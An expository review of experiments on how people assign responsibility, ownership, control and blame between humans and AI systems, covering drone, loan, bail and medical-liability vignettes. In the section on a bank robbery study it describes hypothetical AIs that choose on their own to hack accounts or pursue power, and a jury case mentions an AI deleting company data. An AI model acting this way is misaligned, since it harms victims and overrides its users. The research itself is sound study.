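| The system's responsibility for the crash | 4% |

The same restriction therefore had a much larger effect on felt responsibility than on perceived autonomy or knowledge. The shares are not fully comparable, because participants rated their own responsibility on one item and everything else, except the system's responsibility, on two or three. The causality rating also averages answers about two different ideas, which hides any difference between them. A participant with only one selectable action might agree that she caused the crash, since she clicked, but deny that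 she could have prevented it.

Faas and colleagues call their main measure "moral responsibility", but the item doesn't include the word "moral". Participants could have taken it to mean causing the crash, being in charge of the drone, or deserving blame. A participant could give a lower rating because any one of these seemed to apply less.

The paper gives conflicting evidence on whether people with one option, who felt less responsible, held the AI more responsible instead. According to the abstract, judgements of the AI and its developer did not differ between groups. The results section, however, reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six options in ratings of the system, though not of the developer. Even if ratings of the system rose, they rose much less than people's own sense of responsibility fell, so some of the responsibility may not have been assigned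 to anyone.

Perceived autonomy also fell only in the group with a single option. The researchers asked about it four times, and the published model gives these averages on the seven-point scale:

| Selectable actions | After round 1 | After round 5 | After round 9 | After round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Two | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Four | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
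| Six | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

After the first round, people with only one selectable action still rated their autonomy slightly above the middle of the scale, so a rating of 4.3 can't show that someone had a real choice. Only the differences between groups are informative. *Give Me a Choice* concludes that these differences grew over time. Most of the growth happened between the first and fifth rounds, and the gap between one and two options then shrank from about 1 point to 0.5.

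The experiment is better evidence about restriction than about AI. Every group had the simulated AI, so there is no comparison with people who worked without it. Greying out five of six buttons might have had the same effect if participants had attributed it to a safety rule or a supervisor. The AI was also unusually good. A system that sometimes removed the right action might make people feel less responsible even when it left them four others.

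The groups also had different experiences before the final crash. People with one option had saved the drone in every earlier round unless they had rejected the action or run out of time. The others had often chosen wrongly and then learned why the drone had crashed; in the first round, people with two options were right only about half the time. By the tenth round, the others had reason to think a crash was their own mistake, while people with one option had reason to think it was the AI's. The difference in felt responsibility could come partly from the earlier rounds rather than from the options available on the last flight.

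It was also reasonable for people with one option to feel less responsible, because the AI allowed only the action that failed. A drop in the rating would be more worrying among people who could have prevented the crash.

### Do explanations shift responsibility to the AI?

Designers often add explanations to a recommendation so that users can check it. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested whether explanations also lead users to hold the AI responsible. Their 200 participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than 15,000 dollars, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. About half also saw how much the car's features had contributed to the recommendation. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time. Participants never learned which answers were correct.

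Afterwards, participants rated four statements about responsibility, including "I feel that this outcome is largely due to the AI's estimation" and "The AI should get credit for most of what was accomplished on this task". None of the four was about how responsible the participants themselves felt. An officer can believe that the AI deserves much of the credit for a decision and still accept full responsibility for it, so the scale can't show that users felt less responsible. The average score was 3.3 out of 7, so participants tended to disagree that the outcome was due to the AI.

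Matschak and colleagues' randomized comparison provides little support for their conclusion that explanations shift responsibility towards the AI. Seeing explanations correlated at only 0.10 with how much responsibility participants gave the AI. With 200 people, this gives a p-value of about .16 and an effect size of about 0.2, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.5, so explanations may have had no effect or a moderate one.

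The conclusion relies instead on a chain of associations. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent (p = .006), and people who found it more transparent gave it more responsibility (p < .001). The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not perceived transparency. Someone who likes AI, or who tends to agree with statements, might rate the system's transparency, competence and responsibility highly for that reason alone. All three ratings correlated with one another at more than .6.

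The study's other main finding was that people who assigned more responsibility to the AI more often abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Matschak and colleagues suggest that handing responsibility to the AI makes users less careful. But causation could also run the other way, because participants rated responsibility after finishing all twelve tasks. Someone who had changed several answers to match the AI would be right to say that the outcome was largely due to it. To find out which came first, researchers could manipulate responsibility, for example by telling half the participants that they would have to justify their answers.

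### Control and ownership with and without generative AI

Neither experiment included people who worked without AI. Several recent studies of writing and office tasks did, although most measured control or ownership instead of responsibility.

The largest study, *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), comprised four online experiments with 3,562 participants in total. According to the researchers' summary on the website of the American Association for Physician Leadership, participants did tasks such as writing Facebook posts and drafting emails, with or without generative AI. When people moved from working with the AI to working alone, their sense of control rose, but they became less motivated and more bored. Feeling more in control thus does not always improve how people experience their work,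 which fits Deci and Ryan's distinction between control and autonomy. The result also describes a change between two successive tasks, so people may have felt more in control of the second partly because they had just given up some control in the first.

Psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine", has fallen with AI help in several experiments:

- In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), two kinds of AI writing help lowered ownership by 1.0 and 0.8 points compared with writing unaided.
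- Freise and Moritz (2026), in *Support Or Substitution*, gave 136 people a problem to solve. Ownership was lower with ChatGPT than without it, whether or not participants also received guidance on writing prompts.
- Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Performance*, a conference poster, found lower ownership among people who used AI in a study of 408 participants.

These results agree well, but, as with the essays written with ChatGPT, people may have felt less ownership because they contributed less. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) varied how much people contributed by setting different minimum lengths for the prompts from which an AI wrote a short story. As the minimum rose, participants put more of the plot into their prompts, the stories resembled the prompts more closely, and participants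 felt more ownership. In a second experiment with even longer prompts, ownership levelled off. The first result suggests that ownership ratings partly track what people contributed. The plateau suggests that they don't track it perfectly, or that the extra words added little to the story.

How people work with an AI matters as well as whether they use one. In a preregistered experiment with 269 people and a survey of 270, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that relying on AI reduced people's ownership, their confidence in working without it and the meaning they saw in their work, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*. Active collaboration with the AI lessened these effects. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) compared three ways of dividing a creative writing task. Participants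 were less satisfied when the AI planned, drafted and edited the work and they mainly accepted or rejected its output, a role much like that of a loan officer who only approves recommendations.

Readers can learn little about responsibility from ownership scores unless researchers report the items separately. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes the scale that Joshi and Vogel used, which averages answers to four questions, one each on personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. If AI help lowered the other three answers by 1 point each but left responsibility unchanged, the average would still fall by 0.75. A reader could then conclude that people felt less responsible when they only felt less attached to the story.

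### Hints, excuses and memory

Participants sometimes guess what a researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Questions that name both the tool and the concept make this more likely. In the survey for *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), participants first read that the survey is about how a tool called PaCC affects their sense of agency. They then respond to statements such as "PaCC augmented my sense of agency" and "PaCC diminished my sense of agency". Including both directions is fair, but participants who want to please the developers can still tell which answer to give. They also have to work out what "sense of agency" means and what they are comparing PaCC with.

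Expectations about AI can influence answers even without such hints. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* reports that participants in an experiment judged identical slogans more harshly when a label attributed them to AI. The label also changed how meaningful they found the task and how much effort they wanted to put in. Someone who believes AI takes work away from people may report less ownership of a text before considering how much of it she wrote.

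Researchers can reduce these effects by giving each person only one version of the task and asking about the decision without mentioning the AI. In the drone experiment, each participant did only one version. But they had to say four times whether the available actions restricted them, and those looking at five greyed-out buttons could easily have guessed the reason for the question.

After a bad outcome, people have a further reason to understate their responsibility, because saying "the system decided" can protect them from blame. The drone experiment measured responsibility only after a crash, so it can't separate people who felt less responsible from people who said so to avoid blame. Measuring responsibility after successful flights as well would help. Blame avoidance could hardly explain the result if people with one option also took less credit for successes, but it would be the more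 likely explanation if they took full credit for successes and denied responsibility only for crashes. The study of car prices avoids this problem because participants never learned whether they had been right.

In *Generative Confidants* (2026), an interview study of people who used generative AI for emotional support, many participants reasoned that because they controlled the conversation, they were mainly responsible if something went wrong. One said that the user is "more responsible for the mistake" because nobody had forced them to use the AI. But accepting responsibility is easier in an interview than after a serious error, and people who agree with a general principle may not apply it to themselves.

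People's answers can also depend on when they are asked. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2026), 184 people developed ideas with and without a chatbot. A week later, they were less likely to remember correctly how they had developed an idea if they had used AI. If the loan officer's manager asks about a refusal the next day, she can probably remember reading the recommendation. If an auditor asks six months later, she may sincerely mistake the AI's argument for her own, or her own for the AI's. A rating made immediately after the decision avoids most of this forgetting, but it comes before she has learned what happened to the baker.

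### Does a scale mean the same with and without AI?

Ratings from people working with and without an AI are comparable only if both groups understand the question the same way. Suppose loan officers rate the statement "I was in control of the decision". Those working alone may think of the bank's lending rules, which leave them little room, and choose 4. Those working with the AI may think of their right to override it and choose 6. The AI would seem to have increased their control, although the two groups had interpreted the statement differently.

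Interviews suggest that users mean different things by "control" and "ownership". *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) asked people who had written with AI what "control" meant to them. Some meant giving the AI explicit instructions, and others meant being able to keep to their usual way of writing. One person could edit the AI's sentences freely and feel in control, while another with the same software felt that it had disrupted her process. Participants in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) disagreed about ownership. Some felt that a text was theirs if it reflected their ideas, others only if they had done the writing. If an AI turned an officer's notes into a polished letter, the officer would keep ownership in the first sense but lose some in the second. "Agency" is also ambiguous. When Beacock, Xu and colleagues interviewed daily chatbot users for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived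 gains in human agency* (2026), the users mostly described being able to do more, which is different from feeling in control of the AI.

The format of a question can affect how much ownership and control people report. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) compared two kinds of AI support for people writing about gratitude. The kind of support made no significant difference on an ordinary ownership scale, but it did on a slider that divided ownership between the person and the AI (p = .006), though it explained only about 2 percent of the variation. The type of text people wrote affected their ratings on the control scale (p = .013) but not where they set the control slider.

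These results are compatible because a scale and a slider measure different things. An officer may feel that a letter is entirely hers, yet give the AI a third of it when she has to divide it on a slider. The slider makes her think about the AI's share, which she might otherwise have ignored. It also can't be used for comparisons with unaided work, where there is no AI to receive a share. Neither can the statements about the AI's credit that Matschak and colleagues used.

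Researchers can test statistically whether a scale works the same way in two groups, a property called measurement invariance. They check whether each item relates equally strongly to the underlying feeling in both groups, and whether people with the same level of that feeling give the same answers. If officers with AI help agreed less with "I caused the refusal" than officers working alone who felt equally responsible overall, that item would also be measuring something else, and the groups' averages would not be comparable. The test usually requires a few hundred people. It also requires several items, so it cannot be used on a single item like the one that measured responsibility in the drone experiment. Researchers can at least ask some participants to explain their rating, and check whether those with one option and those with six meant the same thing by responsibility.

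## How people divide responsibility between a human and an AI

If the loan officer's refusal turns out to be discriminatory, her manager, the baker and perhaps a court will also judge how responsible she was. Researchers mostly investigate such judgements with vignette studies, in which people judge a described case instead of acting in one. The researchers keep the harm, the setting and most of the wording constant and randomly vary one or two details between groups of participants, such as whether the officer worked with a colleague or with an AI system. If the groups are large enough, a difference between their average judgements can be attributed to that detail.

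Real cases rarely allow such a controlled comparison, because a bank that uses AI probably differs from one that doesn't in its customers, staff and lending rules. But participants in a vignette study know only what they read and have to imagine the rest. When they read "an AI system", one person may picture a simple scoring formula and another a chatbot that gives counterarguments.

### Eight notions of responsibility

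*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) asked people about bail decisions, which determine whether a defendant is released before trial. It used 100 real cases from Broward County, Florida, where a program called COMPAS had scored how likely each defendant was to reoffend or miss a court date. In one experiment, an AI program or a human advised the judge, who always followed the advice. In the other, the AI program or a human judge made the decision. About 200 people took part in each experiment. Each person read eight cases, four with an AI and four with a human, and rated their agreement with statements about the advisor or decision-maker from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

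The statements covered eight notions of responsibility, which are finer than the four kinds that Porter and colleagues distinguish:

| Notion | Meaning | Ratings of humans and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | It should see to it that something happens, such as the protection of the defendant's rights | Higher for humans |
| Task | Doing this is its own job | Higher for humans |
| Authority | It is in charge of the matter | Higher for humans |
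| Power | It has the skills the job requires | Higher for humans |
| Answerability | It should justify its advice or decision | Slightly higher for human advisors; no significant difference for decision-makers |
| Cause | Its advice or decision led to the outcome | No significant difference |
| Blame or praise | It deserves blame for a bad outcome or praise for a good one | No significant difference in blame; more praise for human decision-makers, but not for human advisors |
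| Liability | It should compensate the people harmed | No significant difference |

People thought an AI had less of a duty than a human to do the job well, but blamed it about as much when things went wrong. They agreed most strongly with the statement that both should justify themselves.

Lima and colleagues explain the similar blame with the Path Model of Blame, a theory by the psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues. According to this theory, people first ask whether someone caused a harm. If the harm was unintended, they then ask whether that person should and could have prevented it. Participants did see the AI and the humans as causing the harm to a similar degree, but they rated the AI lower on obligation and skill. The later steps of the model therefore predict less blame for the AI, which the experiments didn't find. One possible reason is that blame and liability received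 the lowest ratings for both humans and AI, which left less room for a difference.

The experiments compare an AI with a human in the same job. In the advice experiment, participants never rated the judge who followed the advice, so the results can't show whether an AI advisor takes responsibility away from the person it advises.

### A tool that gets credit

In the main study of *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 participants read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant. The assistant was either switched off or warned the driver of a danger, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The story ended with or without a crash. Participants rated the driver's and the assistant's responsibility on separate scales from −100 to 100.

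When there was a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible with an active assistant than with an inactive one (d = 0.54), and rated the assistant 47 points more responsible when it was active. The driver still scored 68 points higher than the active assistant. When the driver avoided a crash, participants rated the driver 43 points less responsible with the active assistant and the assistant 137 points more responsible, which left the two about equal. The AI got far more credit for a success than blame for a failure. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference, and participants described it as a tool throughout.

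In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues removed the AI label from the warning device and used only the crash scenario. They report that people no longer divided responsibility between the driver and the device. The device's rating didn't rise when it was active, a clear contrast with the AI assistant. The evidence about the driver is weaker, because the driver's rating still fell by 17 points when the device was active. The researchers' statistical model gave p = .156 for this drop, but they also report a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 29 points, which excludes zero and overlaps with the interval for the AI assistant (17 to 38 points). An active warning device may therefore reduce the responsibility people assign to the driver, whether or not it contains AI.

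### Working beside an AI or beside a colleague

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent set of vignette experiments on this question. Its four studies describe a bank employee who processes loan applications with either a human colleague or an AI system. An internal investigation finds that the two-member team made a mistake, but nothing in the story indicates which member was at fault.

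Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant that the person they were judging was more responsible. Depending on the condition, they judged an employee or imagined being in the team themselves.

| Study | Person judged | Mistake | Score beside an AI | Score beside a human | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Oneself | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
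| 2 (602 people) | An employee | Falsified financial information | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | An employee | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | Oneself | Loans too large to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 (601 people) | An employee called Jo | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Oneself | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

(For the falsification case, an overview table in the paper prints 65.6 instead of 64.6, but only 64.6 fits the other published figures.)

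In all six comparisons, participants assigned more responsibility to a human paired with an AI than to one paired with another human. The first study's result was marginal (p = .036), but the later results were much stronger (p < .001). Better measurement may explain part of this difference, since the first study used a single slider and the others averaged three. The first study's slider also ran from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible" without naming the partner, so some participants may have rated only their own responsibility instead of dividing it between the two.

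Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, although their data and code are open. Selective analysis could have made the effect look larger, but it is unlikely to explain all of it because so many results are consistent.

The researchers find it remarkable that people took more responsibility when they could have blamed the AI. In the fourth study, participants still gave themselves about 9 points less responsibility than other participants gave Jo, whether or not the partner was human. Working with an AI raised the scores for oneself and for Jo by similar amounts.

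Responses also varied considerably around the averages. In the falsification case, the standard deviation was 11 points when two humans shared responsibility and 23 when a human and an AI did. Most people apparently gave two colleagues roughly equal shares, but they disagreed about how much responsibility an AI could bear.

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that the only rational answer would have been an even split, since the story gave no reason to blame either team member. That holds for two human employees, but someone who agrees with Porter and colleagues that an AI can't bear moral responsibility would give the human all of it, or split it between the human and the bank or developer if the slider allowed it. By that standard, the 35 to 52 percent that participants assigned to the AI was too much. Their answers fit the finding by Longin and colleagues that people give AI systems a real share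 of responsibility.

### Does the AI seem less free to choose?

Nyilasy and colleagues propose perceived autonomy as the explanation, meaning how freely each team member seems to make its own choices. An AI works within its instructions, its training and its role in the organisation. People may therefore see the human as the one who could have questioned or overridden the decision, much as they blame an employee less for following orders than for acting on her own initiative.

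To test this, the researchers had participants in the second study divide autonomy between the two team members, again with sliders. The human scored about 71 when paired with an AI and 53 when paired with another human. A mediation analysis estimated that 5.3 points of the 12.2-point increase in responsibility went together with this difference in autonomy, leaving 6.8 points that did not. Perceived autonomy therefore accounts for less than half of the effect, even if the analysis is right.

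The researchers tested two other explanations and found support for neither. The first was that working with an AI threatens people's sense of their own worth, which might lead them to compensate by taking responsibility for mistakes. But participants working with an AI did not feel significantly more threatened, and people who did feel threatened took less responsibility. The second was that people see less of a mind in an AI. Participants did see less of one, but how much of a mind they saw in their partner did not predict how they divided responsibility.

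The contrast between autonomy and mind may come partly from how the researchers measured them. Participants rated autonomy immediately after responsibility, on the same kind of slider, and someone who had just given the human 70 might well do so again. They rated the partner's mind on ordinary seven-point scales that didn't mention the human. Answers in the same format tend to correlate more strongly than answers in different formats. A better test would randomly vary the AI's autonomy, for example by telling half the participants that it could approve loans without asking anyone.

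### Why a fixed total matters

These results are compatible with the finding that an active AI assistant makes a driver less responsible, because the studies used different baselines. Longin and colleagues compared a driver who had AI help with one whose assistant was switched off, which is close to driving alone. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human partner, and none of their participants judged an employee who had processed the loans alone.

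The slider also makes the scores depend on each other. Whatever the AI doesn't get, the human must. Suppose people rated our loan officer and her partner on separate scales from 0 to 100, and a researcher then converted the ratings into shares:

| Situation | Officer's rating | Partner's rating | Officer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | 90 | – | 100% |
| Decides with a colleague | 70 | 70 | 50% |
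| Decides with an AI | 70 | 40 | 64% |

In this invented example, the officer is less responsible with the AI than alone, and as responsible as she is with a colleague. Yet her share of the responsibility is 14 points higher with the AI than with the colleague, about the difference that Nyilasy and colleagues found in the falsification case. People who consider the AI less responsible than a colleague have to move the slider towards the human, even if their opinion of the human hasn't changed.

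Responsibility doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. If two officers agree to falsify a file, each can be fully responsible. A fixed total makes sense when people must divide something limited, such as the damages in a lawsuit. To find out whether using an AI makes a person more or less responsible, researchers need separate ratings for the person and the AI, and a condition in which the person decides alone.

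### Compared with deciding alone

In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) asked participants to read a story in which a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In different versions, the judge decides alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer, or both. The advice is to give either probation, which the judge does, or prison, which the judge rejects. Participants rated how much they blamed each party.

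In the researchers' first study, with about 2,800 people, following the algorithm increased blame on the judge by 9 percent of the scale's length, although their preregistration had predicted a reduction. Rejecting the algorithm's advice increased blame by about 6 percent. These effects are small (d ranged from 0.16 to 0.28 in the study), and they were not significant in a second preregistered study with 1,423 people. That study had around 470 people in each group, enough to detect a d of 0.28 almost every time, so the true increase is probably smaller than the first study suggested. Neither study supports the idea that a judge can escape blame by following an algorithm.

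Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't subtract this blame from the judge's. A slider with a fixed total would have forced them to. The judge also received about the same blame whether the advice came from an algorithm or a probation officer. This suggests that the higher human scores in the bank studies may partly reflect lower ratings of the AI rather than higher ratings of the human. However, the roles also differ, because a judge who takes advice clearly makes the decision, while the bank's team members decided together.

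In the second study, Ozer and colleagues also asked whether the judge should have relied more on personal judgement. People who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to think so, and those who thought so assigned more blame. The researchers caution that this link is not very robust, but it would explain why following advice does not always protect a person from blame, since some people see it as neglecting one's duty. When the judge rejected the advice, people with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33 percent more than those with the least.

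MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports the opposite effect. Participants judged decisions whose results suggested racial bias in courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare. They held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in these areas. A human advisor's contribution reduced the decision-maker's perceived responsibility about as much. This research brief gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is weaker evidence than the preregistered studies of the judge.

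The two sets of results may differ partly because they involve different kinds of wrong. When a decision looks biased, people have to work out whether the decision-maker was prejudiced, and an algorithm's recommendation offers a more innocent explanation. In the drunk-driving case, nobody suspected the judge of a bad motive. The judge's fault was poor judgement, and relying on an algorithm doesn't excuse that. No experiment has compared the two kinds of wrong directly. In both sets of results, an AI advisor and a human advisor affected the decision-maker's responsibility in much the same way.

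### Who gave the order?

Unlike the bank and courtroom studies, Carro and Lagnado's (2026) *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* varied how much the AI decided for itself, in five experiments about a bank robbery by computer. In one version, a user tells an AI system to make money by hacking into bank accounts, and it obeys. In another, the user only asks it to make money, and it decides on its own to hack the accounts. The researchers then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human carried it out. Participants rated how far each party had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100. Each condition had about 50 to 80 participants.

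| Instruction | Human: cause | Human: blame | AI: cause | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack banks | 82 | 87 | 62 | 47 |
| AI tells human to hack banks | 84 | 87 | 56 | 57 |
| Human tells AI to make money; AI chooses hacking | 51 | 50 | 80 | 74 |
| AI tells human to make money; human chooses hacking | 93 | 94 | 27 | 26 |

When the order was to hack, people held the human mainly responsible, whether the human had given the order or carried it out. A human who obeyed that order was rated 87 for blame, while an AI that obeyed it was rated 47. When the order was harmless, people mostly blamed whoever had chosen the crime, although they blamed a human more than an AI for that choice. The two ratings for a scenario often add up to well over 100, which shows that people don't naturally treat responsibility as a fixed total.

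Carro and Lagnado also favour perceived autonomy as an explanation, because people may assume that a human can refuse an order and that an AI can't. Their experiments come closer to testing this than the mediation analysis in the bank studies, since they changed the AI's freedom directly. But they also changed the user's conduct, from ordering a crime to making an innocent request, which alone would reduce the user's blame. A third version, in which the AI also set its own goal of gaining power and decided to steal money for that purpose, separates the two better. Although this made the AI far more autonomous, participants rated its causal role and blame about the same as when it had chosen only the method. If autonomy matters, its effect seems to level off once the AI makes the harmful choice itself.

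Even when people rate each party on a separate scale, their rating of one party can depend on which others are described. In one experiment, researchers added a developer that had failed to test the AI's security. Participants rated the developer as a major cause. Compared with participants who read the version without a developer, they rated the AI about the same but the user as less of a cause, even though the new story also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised. In another experiment, researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. The user's causal rating was 25, compared with 51 when the AI was described as a single system.

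These last comparisons are weaker than the ones within each experiment because the researchers recruited the groups separately instead of randomly assigning people to versions, and the participants in the later experiments were seven to nine years older on average. Still, the results suggest that readers may find the loan officer less responsible if a report on her refusal also describes the software company and the managers who bought the system than if it mentions only her and the AI.

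### When the AI can't take the blame

Most of these studies let participants assign responsibility to the AI, but jurors have to divide fault among people and companies because, under current American law, an AI system can't be a defendant or pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how people reassign the AI's share. In a preregistered experiment, 199 people acted as jurors in two of four cases, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and an AI that deleted a company's data. They first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer (the company that offered the system). Then they learned that the AI could not bear legal fault and divided it again among the other three.

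About 36 percent of the participants initially gave the AI some of the fault. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three of them made the same initial division, with 10 percent for the victim, 40 for the deployer, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. They then redistributed the AI's 15 percent quite differently:

| What the participant did | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
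| Kept the others' proportions the same | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Gave more to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Whether blame "leaked" from the AI to the victim or the user depends on how much of the AI's blame the deployer should have received. If the deployer should take all of it, as an employer does for an employee, blame leaked in 73 percent of the answers that had given the AI some fault. If people may divide the AI's share among the others in proportion to their existing shares, it leaked in 27 percent. Some of the changes between people's first and second answers may be ordinary inconsistency, which can't be ruled out because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list.

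The shift matters because each percentage point of fault assigned to the victim can reduce the compensation, and in some US states a victim with any fault receives nothing. It also shows that the bank studies might have had different results with more options. Their slider offered only the employee and the AI, so participants couldn't assign responsibility to the managers who had paired them. Participants who thought the AI couldn't be blamed could only blame the employee.

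### Imagined juries and real doctors

Most medical malpractice cases settle out of court or take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, so researchers also use invented cases to study how jurors might judge doctors who use AI. The article describes a March 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, although an AI had correctly flagged the scan as abnormal. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, and in the other, the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI. Nearly 75 percent found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist read it twice. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95 percent confidence interval for the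 difference is roughly 11 to 33 percentage points.

The radiologist made the same mistake with the same AI in both versions, and the patient suffered the same harm. Jurors seem to have credited the radiologist for judging independently, even though the judgement was wrong, much like the people who thought the judge in the drunk-driving case should have relied less on the algorithm.

The AI's advice can also make a doctor look worse. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with more than 1,300 participants. Michael Bernstein, who led the experiment, warned that missing an abnormality the AI had found could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI. Mock jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had also missed the problem, or if the jurors learned how often the AI made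 errors.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, studied advice on treatment, and Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated their experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. A patient with ovarian cancer came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The American averages were:

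| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, the AI's support raised the rating by a significant amount, about 0.4 points (d of roughly 0.26). This explains why Americans found it about equally reasonable to accept or reject a recommendation of the unusual dose. A doctor who accepted it had the AI's support but departed from standard care, and a doctor who rejected it followed standard care but went against the AI.

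The pattern was less regular in Germany. The AI's support made a significant difference among physicians only for the unusual dose, and among other Germans only for the standard one. The physicians' answers matter most there because German courts appoint their own medical experts and rely heavily on them. When Tacconelli and colleagues tested whether accepting and rejecting the unusual dose were equivalent, they counted any difference smaller than d = 0.5 as unimportant. That is a generous limit, larger than the effect of the AI's support in the American sample.

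All these participants judged alone and had nothing at stake. Real American jurors hear competing experts and have to agree with one another, and discussion could strengthen or correct the first impression an AI makes. The facts are also much clearer in a vignette. A real court may have to establish whether the radiologist looked at the scan properly, or what the AI displayed at the time, before considering who was at fault.

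Participants in the bank studies who took responsibility for the team's mistake were only imagining themselves in the case. They risked neither their jobs nor a lawsuit, and they had no actions of their own to remember and defend. A real loan officer would know how carefully she had read the file, and she would have good reason to say that the AI had misled her. In the drone experiment, people did act, and those whom the AI had left with one option felt less responsible, although they too had nothing to lose. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only what people said, not whether people would report an error, apologise or accept a penalty.

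People who expect to be blamed for a decision may decide differently, even before any case reaches court. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, describes the incentive for a doctor who doubts the AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". A radiologist who believes this may order another scan to be safe, leaving the patient with the cost and the worry.

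## How far people follow AI advice

A radiologist who expects to be punished for disagreeing with an AI may stop disagreeing with it. The AI would then effectively make the decisions, even though its official role is to advise. Researchers can't tell whether this happens from ratings of control or responsibility, so they compare the advice people receive with the decisions they then make.

### Weight of advice, switching and overriding

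For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a first estimate and the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the loan officer puts the baker's risk of default at 40 percent, the AI puts it at 60, and she settles on 55. She has moved 15 of the 20 points towards the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 means she settled halfway between the two estimates, and 1 means she adopted the AI's estimate.

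The formula can give extreme weights when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the AI had said 41 and the officer had settled on 43, the weight would be 3. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore leaves out cases where the gap was under five units and cuts off weights below 0 or above 1. The average weight was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. A different calculation, which fits a single weight to many forecasts, gave 0.55 for the human expert. Weights from different studies are therefore comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

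Different behaviour can also produce the same average. If every officer moves 40 percent of the way towards the advice, the average weight is 0.4. It is also 0.4 if officers copy the AI in four files out of ten and ignore it in the other six, but then the AI has effectively decided those four files.

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers count how often people change their minds or reject the advice. The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. The override rate is the share of all cases in which the final answer differs from the advice. Suppose the officer judges 100 files before seeing the recommendations, disagrees with the AI on 20 of them, and switches to its answer on 15. Her switching rate is 75 percent and her override rate is 5 percent. The override rate suggests that she almost always defers to the AI, although she reached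 its answer independently in 80 files. Douer and Meyer's entropy-based score has the same weakness. The switching rate avoids this problem but requires a first answer, and people may be more reluctant to change an answer once they have committed to it.

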